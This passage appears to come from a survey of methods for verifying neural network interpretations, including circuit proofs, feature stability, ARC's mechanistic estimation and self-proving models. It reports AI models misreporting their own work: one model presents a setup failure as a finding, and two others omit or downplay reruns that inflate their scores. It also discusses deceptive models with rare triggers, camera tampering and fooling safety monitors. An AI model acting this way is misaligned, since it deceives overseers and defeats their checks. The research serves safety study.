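The usual search checks the parts one at a time and deletes each one the circuit works without. In the toy network, it deletes v₆ and then can delete nothing more, leaving five parts even though v₁ alone would work. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, since v₁ works but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Requiring both guarantees at once ensures the property if the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of activations from different pictures in the patching region could also come from a single picture there.

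A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit, as in the earlier network that computed the same number twice. In the toy network, v₂ and v₄ together match the output as closely as v₁ does, and so do three other pairs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a trained network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and on average 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. XOR has only four exact inputs, so a perfect match on all four is as good as a proof, but more than 45,000 explanations are consistent with that match.

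Something similar happens in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question shifted the models' preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, at least two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons were each enough to cause the shift.

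### Proved circuits and sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues compared their method with one that runs the same search but checks the circuit only on sample pictures. They looked for circuits made of neurons in one network and of filters, which are small detectors applied across a whole image, in the other three. The table gives averages for the input guarantee.

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in the circuit (sampled / proved) | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time (sampled / proved) |
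|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| German traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the proved circuits held across the region, which the method guarantees by deleting a part only when the verifier confirms that the rest still matches. More interestingly, this took only one to three additional parts on average. The regions were small, with pixel values changing by 0.001 to 0.015 depending on the task, so most sampled circuits failed on pictures that look the same to a person.

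The comparison overstates the proofs' advantage, though, because the sampling method checked each circuit on just three pictures of the same class, without any altered copies. Also testing a few hundred slightly changed pictures would probably have caught many of the failures with little extra computation. The results also depend on the measure, which in the table is how far the score for the correct answer may drift. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the digit circuits to keep the right digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73 percent of the sampled circuits held.

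Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found by ordinary patching met the patching guarantee, depending on the task and on whether the constant patched in was zero or an average. For the photographs, the proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes each to produce. The verifier ran out of time on 31 percent of the ordinary circuits for that task, and the comparison excludes them.

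Proving that a circuit matches the network over a wider range of inputs can require a circuit so large that it explains little. When the pixels of the digits could move by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits matched the network across the whole range, and the proved ones grew to 28.8 of 31 neurons on average, which is nearly the whole network. Each proof also covers only small changes to three pictures, so even a proof for the narrower range doesn't show how the network recognises a 7 in general.

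A different kind of guarantee deals with the choice of pictures. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run any circuit-finding method many times, each time leaving out a random selection of the examples, and keep only the parts that the method picks almost every time. If each example has a probability p of being left out and a part appears in more than a share τ of the runs, it will stay in the circuit after any r changes to the set of examples, where

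r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The number of runs is finite, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It needs no verifier, which let the researchers apply it to GPT-2 and to large image networks. But it covers only the method's consistency, so a method that ignored the network and always returned the same ten neurons would pass.

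### What happens to features when a sentence changes

The match matters even more for the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Ladner and Althoff first measured how stable the interpretation is. They took the 20 most active features at one word of a sentence and asked how many would remain in the top 20 after a rewording. Their measure is

overlap = features in both top 20s / features in either.

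An overlap of 1 means all 20 stay, and an overlap of 0.33 means 10 do. A minor change replaces one earlier word with a synonym. For a major change, another language model rephrases the sentence. The values in the table are averages over all layers.

| Model | Sparse autoencoder (minor / major) | Transcoder (minor / major) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.31 |
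| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 / 0.20 | not tested |

These are worst cases, and the actual paraphrases may reduce the overlap much less. Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the activations for the reworded sentences and searched it for the point where the overlap was lowest. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

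Ladner and Althoff's main example has the same weakness. In a sentence about how someone could culture a sample in a laboratory, four of the eight most active features at "culture" had labels related to biology. They removed all four by searching inside the box for a point that suppressed exactly those features, but they present a synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", as enough to do so. Removing these features could mislead a safety monitor that reads the labels.

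### Bounding the gap

The other half of the study asks how closely the replacement network follows the model. A sparse autoencoder should reproduce the activations h that it receives, so the property to prove is

|h − autoencoder(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the box,

where the limit applies to each activation separately. (For a transcoder, the left side is the difference between its output and that of the layer it imitates.) A search for bad cases shows that the true gap is at least a certain size, and the verifier proves that it is at most another. One sentence and one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

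For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved gap was typically below 1, about as much as the rewording changed the model's own activations. The proved gap widened in later layers, but so did the gap that the search found, so loose bounds are not the only cause. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers may be too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the gap a verifier would have to allow for. This cut the proved bound by about 90 percent. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9, which should make the result easier to read.

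The improvement is smaller than it sounds. After retraining, the median bound was still about 50, although the box around a typical sentence extended less than 1 in any direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. Retraining also made the autoencoder worse close to the original sentence. When activations could move by only 0.01, the median bound rose from 11.0 to 30.4. Researchers who mostly interpret ordinary text might reasonably prefer the original autoencoder.

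A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value within the box. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 passed this test. The others may also stay, but the verifier could not prove it.

### Is the model unstable, or the interpretation?

Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to the model. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21 percent of the minor paraphrases. If the model computes something different after a synonym swap, the feature list in a faithful interpretation should change too.

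That is a fair defence of the replacement network, but the 21 percent figure does not show how much of the instability it explains, because it comes from real paraphrases and the overlap figures come from the worst points in a box. A changed prediction may also mean little, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two almost equally likely words. A proof that the gap is small would help more, since a replacement network that follows the model closely cannot introduce large activation changes that the model lacks.

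Even a gap of zero would not make the features stable. Suppose a layer has two activations, p and q, neither of them negative. One autoencoder has the features p and q and reproduces both exactly. Another has the features

s = p + q, t = max(0, p − q), u = max(0, q − p),

and recovers p as ½(s + t − u) and q as ½(s − t + u), which is also exact for every input. Now let the activations change slightly, from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50). In the first autoencoder, the same two features stay active. In the second, t switches off and u switches on. A verifier would give both a perfect score, yet an auditor would read "nothing much changed" from one and "the other side is now ahead" from the other.

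Real replacement networks also vary in this way. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point, some of its features do not reappear. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that tend to reappear have labels that predict their activity better. The share of these features whose labels score perfectly is about 4.5 times the share among unstable features. Retraining is an experiment, and it gives information about the features that a bound on the gap does not.

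### From a verified part to a name

Neither study proves that the name given to a feature or circuit is right. Ladner and Althoff took their labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. Hadad and colleagues used heatmaps to examine what a few filters respond to, and offer this only as an informal illustration. In one picture of a bird, a filter included only in the proved circuit responded strongly to the area with most of the disturbance. They suggest that the filter may help steady the circuit, but the proof shows only that the circuit containing it stays close to the network.

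Yavuz shows that neurons can be mislabeled even when the causal evidence looks good. In a small Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the values were almost the same for every question. The answer therefore depended on a constant signal from these neurons, although the first result could suggest that they store the capital. A proof that sets everything outside the circuit to zero could well require such neurons, and someone would still have to vary the question to find out that they carry no information about which city is the capital.

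Language models write most feature labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object that language models both write and grade the labels, with no correct answers to check against. Their system has several models describe each feature, shows people where the descriptions or scores disagree, and lets them judge selected features by hand.

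A label can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. He found that 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other feature, and that 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The experts' notes suggest that these features differ, with some responding mainly in algebra or scientific text and others predicting words such as "are" and "were". The usual score cannot show whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, because it only measures whether the label predicts when that one feature is active.

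Proofs can support a label that has an exact definition, such as "the smaller of a and b" in the network with four hidden neurons. For "plural nouns", researchers could list words and have a computer check that, in a fixed set of sentences, the feature is active on every listed word and on no others. They would still need to look at more examples to learn whether the feature responds to the plural or to something that usually comes with it, such as a final "s".

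## Can calculation from the weights replace both proofs and tests?

A proof about a large network has to allow for all its small errors adding up in the worst way, which usually makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. Tests avoid this problem, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, wants to calculate a best estimate of a model's behaviour from its weights. The estimate would be less certain than a proof, but it might account for behaviour too rare to turn up in any test.

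An example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows what such a calculation could save. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this out would require running the model on about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

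The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always held together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof that used no information about how the conditions are related could guarantee only that the probability is at most one in a million.

### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It gives a best guess by treating quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, if the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth of them should be 0. Mathematicians find this convincing, although they considered a proof out of reach when ARC wrote about it.

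Unlike a valid proof, such a guess may need correcting when we notice something it left out. For example, a small logic circuit returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each input is a coin toss. Both inputs in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time, so the default estimate of the chance that the circuit returns 1 is ¼ · ¼ = 1/16. Once we notice that x₂ appears in both pairs, the estimate rises to 1/8, the chance that all three inputs are 1.

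For networks, the advantage of a heuristic argument is that it lets researchers assume unrelated errors mostly cancel out. ARC applied this reasoning to the network that Gross and colleagues had trained to find the largest of several numbers. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

An overlooked connection can make a heuristic estimate badly wrong. ARC proposes to address this by searching thoroughly for structure, because it conjectures that whenever an estimate looks sound but fails, some structure explains the failure.

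More recently, ARC has called these mechanistic estimates. A mid-2026 overview by an ARC researcher uses prime numbers to show how they differ from sampling. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If the values of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 20, sampling gives 20/1,000 = 0.02, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble the ones checked. The mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to be +1 or −1, and gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

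The second estimate relies on +1 and −1 being equally common, which mathematicians have proved, and on the values of different numbers being uncorrelated. The overview describes the lack of correlation as unproved but says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The overview appeared months before Alpöge released the proof of that hypothesis.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour that has been examined. The rule is meant for deceptive models, whose good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of what they do elsewhere.

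### Two standards of success

ARC judges its estimates in two ways. The more practical one is to compare them with random sampling. If someone runs a model on N random inputs and averages the results, then

expected squared error = variance of the model's output / N.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling with about the same amount of computation. The estimator may receive an explanation of the structure in the weights, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the weights themselves. ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the model, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

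The intuition is that deliberately choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. This is a bold claim because it implies, for example, that someone could predict how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures understanding. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correctly guessed coin toss is worth 1 bit. The rule is

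total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An explanation adds surprise each time it relies on something that could have been different. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
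|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually returns TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. In this case the explanation amounts to a proof, but the earlier explanations also reduce the surprise without being proofs.

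ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied. If only one random network in 1,000 performed as well as the trained one, for example, that amount would be about 10 bits. If the total is larger, something that training produced still counts as luck under the explanation.

### Three small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest studying those that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

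The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. After reading x₀, its two neurons hold

p = max(0, x₀) and q = max(0, −x₀).

After reading x₁, they hold

r = max(0, x₁ − p + q) and s = max(0, −x₁ + p − q).

Since p − q is always x₀, r is positive when x₀ is smaller and s is positive when x₁ is smaller.

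The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off. Its decision depends on the sign of

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. A positive D means that the network picks x₁ as the smaller number. In four of the regions, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs in two thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁, which together span an angle of about 1/2,048 radian. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and

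error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The explanation also does well on surprise. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4 more, and finding them equal to within 1 part in 2,048 in two regions adds 22. The total is about 40 bits, and almost nothing remains unexplained. ARC thinks it's plausible that training had to apply about that much selection, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

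Checking the regions one by one would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure about this.

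The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Some hold the largest number so far with one position left out. When the position left out contains the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but that network needs 22 neurons, and ARC has not managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The trained network's other 11 neurons have many more connections than the five ARC roughly understands, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as the neurons get more complex.

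Many researchers would regard this as a promising partial interpretation, but ARC calls it incomplete because it does not lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. In January 2026, ARC challenged others to match sampling on this network and said success on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. By November, ARC had announced no method on its blog that met either standard. According to the mid-2026 overview, ARC also does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs to be told about structure.

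### Passing distributions through a network

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the main result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

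A single neuron shows the basic idea. Let it compute max(0, z) with

z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then z has a normal distribution too, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

The next layer is harder because the neuron's output is never negative and so no longer follows a bell curve. When a neuron adds up many such outputs, the sum follows a bell curve only approximately. Wu and colleagues track the difference using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is and how three neurons vary together. For an exact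 bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero.

Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each layer of neurons, replace the function max(0, z) with a polynomial that approximates it, and use this to update the cumulants.
4. After the last layer, return the means.

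The network never runs on an actual input. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer. For a wide network with n neurons per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activation functions, a version of the method matches sampling's accuracy with about n times less computation. This holds at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

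These factors count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often still takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000.

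### The public contest

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these methods. AIcrowd allowed any approach, including sampling, and ranked entries by accuracy within a limited amount of computation.

The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons each, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, cites a participant's measurements showing that the advantage of ARC's own third-order method over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

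For the second phase, the organisers switched to 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. The switch reduced that ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in their four-layer experiments.

The change had the intended effect. *Everything we tried*, by a participant who goes by 504aldo, reported a score about 200 times better than pure sampling's. The score combines squared error with the computation used. Claude wrote the entry's code under 504aldo's direction, and the method uses third-order cumulants and an approximation to the fourth that takes little computation. That approximation includes a table of constants fitted on eight example networks, so the estimate isn't deduced purely from the weights and relies on other networks resembling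 those eight. The reported score also comes from the public leaderboard, while the final ranking depends on a new run with unseen networks.

The contest supports the idea that calculation can beat sampling when a network is wide compared with its depth. All the weights were random, so the contest does not test whether this works for trained networks.

### From random weights to trained models

ARC compares its result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the remaining step is to show how to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes to maintain, alongside the model, an explanation of which ones matter. It would accept an explanation that took as much computation to build as the model took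 to train.

The finished weights may not be enough to produce such an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be done to a network. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, pointed out that relying on records from training could be a serious problem for a company that kept building on an old model, because it might have to train a new one from scratch.

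Real inputs cause a separate problem, because cumulant propagation starts from a distribution with a known formula and nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. The overview says that no calculation from the weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help, so ARC would use samples to learn about the inputs and calculation only to learn about the model. ARC considers sampling the inputs safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have shaped the model. ARC has spent very little time on the details.

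### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi explained his doubts about the plan in a 2025 series of posts that ARC recommends. He put the chance of the full plan working at roughly zero and said that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 percent.

His biggest worry was about facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why. Any explanation of the model has to include such facts as unexplained assumptions. But if another allowed assumption is that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation will not expose a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

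A search for the best explanation could also turn up explanations that the model itself hasn't learned. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity accounts for both. The search might then use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the deception.

Mark Xu of ARC replied that ordinary training already involves a choice between memorising facts and finding general rules. A model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" and learns general rules for falling objects, though nobody specifies which facts to treat in which way. Xu suggested that a good measure of explanations might settle the matter just as automatically. Matolcsi was not persuaded. He answered that training only has to find something that performs well, while the search for explanations must reliably uncover scheming even when this does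 not improve the model's performance.

Hilton at first hoped to set the problem aside by working on purely mathematical tasks. After more thought, he agreed with Matolcsi that the problem arises in every realistic application, since any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. He still expected it to be easier once ARC had a working theory of explanations for mathematical tasks.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has since returned to it, gave a bolder answer in 2026. He argued that an explanation should assume only facts about the data and derive everything the model computes from them. For instance, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. He also argued that the explanation should prefer simple facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that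 "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a basic fact about the world. A single explanation about as large as the model would cover all of the model's structure, so ARC would no longer have to decide which behaviour to explain.

Christiano's answer is clearer than the earlier ones and easier to refute, but as he acknowledged, it makes the plan more ambitious. It depends on explaining trained networks completely, and ARC has not yet done so even for a network with 432 parameters.

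### False alarms and very rare triggers

ARC suggests detecting catastrophes with other AI systems that examine the model's outputs at length. Another objection is that a more capable model might fool these systems. ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means working out why outputs normally look safe and then flagging any that look safe for an unusual reason. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they might also show it because the AI has tampered with them.

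Harmless behaviour can be unusual too. An AI that moved the diamond to a better safe for the first time might set off the same alarm. Explanations in terms of goals can also fail to distinguish tampering from honest work. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true of an AI that tampers with the cameras and could be true of an honest guard. Hilton named false alarms as one of the objections he took most seriously. According to the overview, nobody has managed to turn anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

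Hilton was also concerned that an estimate's error might hide very small probabilities. If a model misbehaves only on a trigger that appears once in 10³⁰ inputs, an estimate with an error of one in a billion cannot distinguish it from a safe model. ARC would therefore also search for distributions of inputs on which catastrophes are more likely. The estimator must handle inputs that nobody can sample, because the trigger may be impossible for anyone to produce, such as the factors of a number too large to factor.

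Hilton's team tested several methods on language models with one to four layers. The method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, so Matolcsi regarded the outcome as a negative result. Wu and colleagues later got much better results, but on random networks.

### An estimate that nobody can read

ARC does not expect people to understand its explanations. They could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimating algorithm has to use them. If the method worked, a company might learn that its model causes a catastrophe less than once in a trillion uses without learning anything about what the model represents.

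Calculating a network's average output from its weights would give evidence about outputs, with the same limits as a proof about outputs. Networks A and B both return the larger of two numbers. If the two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both networks have an average output of 2/3. An estimator could get this average exactly right for both and still not show that only B's hidden layer carries the smaller number.

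An estimator can also calculate properties of hidden layers. Entries in the contest had to estimate the average activation of every neuron, although only the last layer counted towards the ranking. In principle, the same kind of calculation could predict how a probe's average score differs between test prompts and real ones. Researchers would still need experiments to choose the probe and to check whether it responds to testing or only to the format of the prompts.

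## Can an AI supply the proof about itself?

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs, so a model might also be able to prove things about its own network. Whether anyone should rely on such a proof depends on how it is checked. A model that reviews its own proof may repeat the mistake it made when writing it, while a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

### Rechecking an answer

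*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after the review.

A review does harm when it spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it corrects 5 of its 20 wrong answers but changes 8 of the 80 right ones, so its score falls to 77. In general, if a is the share of answers that were right at first, a review helps only if

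chance of repairing a wrong answer / chance of spoiling a right one > a / (1 − a).

This ratio has to exceed 4 at 80 percent and 19 at 95 percent, so a better model needs a much more careful reviewer.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the finding, and in the same year Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot in which models correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own.

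Newer models also judge their own work poorly when a task has no single right answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more so.

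Rechecking each step can also miss a mistake in the setup. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could have made this mistake even if its arithmetic was correct.

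Sometimes a model notices a problem and leaves it out of its report or barely mentions it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training technique. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, Sol did not mention them at all, and people had to check every result.

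### Answers that come with a certificate

An outside check avoids these problems if it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or honesty. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving models", which answer a question and then have to prove to a simple checking program, written by people, that the answer is right.

Suppose the question is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 53 and adds a certificate:

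53 = 1 · 212 − 1 · 159.

The program confirms that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 · 53 and 159 = 3 · 53) and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A wrong answer cannot pass both checks. For example, 1 also divides both numbers, but adding and subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53, so no such equation can produce 1.

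The answer is therefore certain even if the model is careless or dishonest. But the certificate doesn't show how the model found it. The model could submit the same equation whether it used Euclid's method of repeated division, tried every number from 159 downwards, or memorised the answer from its training data.

Some claims are easier to prove through questions and answers. Suppose you are colour-blind and someone claims that two balls, which look identical to you, have different colours. You hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. Someone who saw no difference would be right half the time, so their chance of guessing correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million. Amit and colleagues allow exchanges like this, called interactive proofs.

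The checking program must meet two requirements. An honest prover must be able to convince it of every right answer, and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing it of any wrong answer to any question. Both requirements cover all inputs, whereas the trained model's success rate at proving its answers is only an average over typical inputs.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters.

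| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of successful exchanges with the checking program | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the program accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In 38.5 percent of cases, the model in the second row gave the right answer but failed to prove it, so finding the answer and writing the certificate were partly separate abilities. A failed proof is also weak evidence of a mistake, because the best model failed to prove 4 percent of its answers and about two thirds of those were right.

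The method needs a question for which someone can write a reliable checking program. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that self-proving models rely on hand-written checking programs, and they study trained networks as checkers instead. That would extend the idea to questions without exact rules, but someone would then have to establish that the trained checker is reliable. People are not a perfect substitute either, because the classical guarantees assume that the checker carries out every step exactly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most work on verifying models' outputs either uses the checks to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

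### Proofs with millions of lines

A model that writes proofs in Lean is also self-proving in this sense, with Lean as the checking program. Using Lean allows a much wider range of questions, because it can check proofs in almost any area of mathematics.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes one of the largest examples, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments and many minor errors. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the company's November 2026 release, a Lean version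 of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

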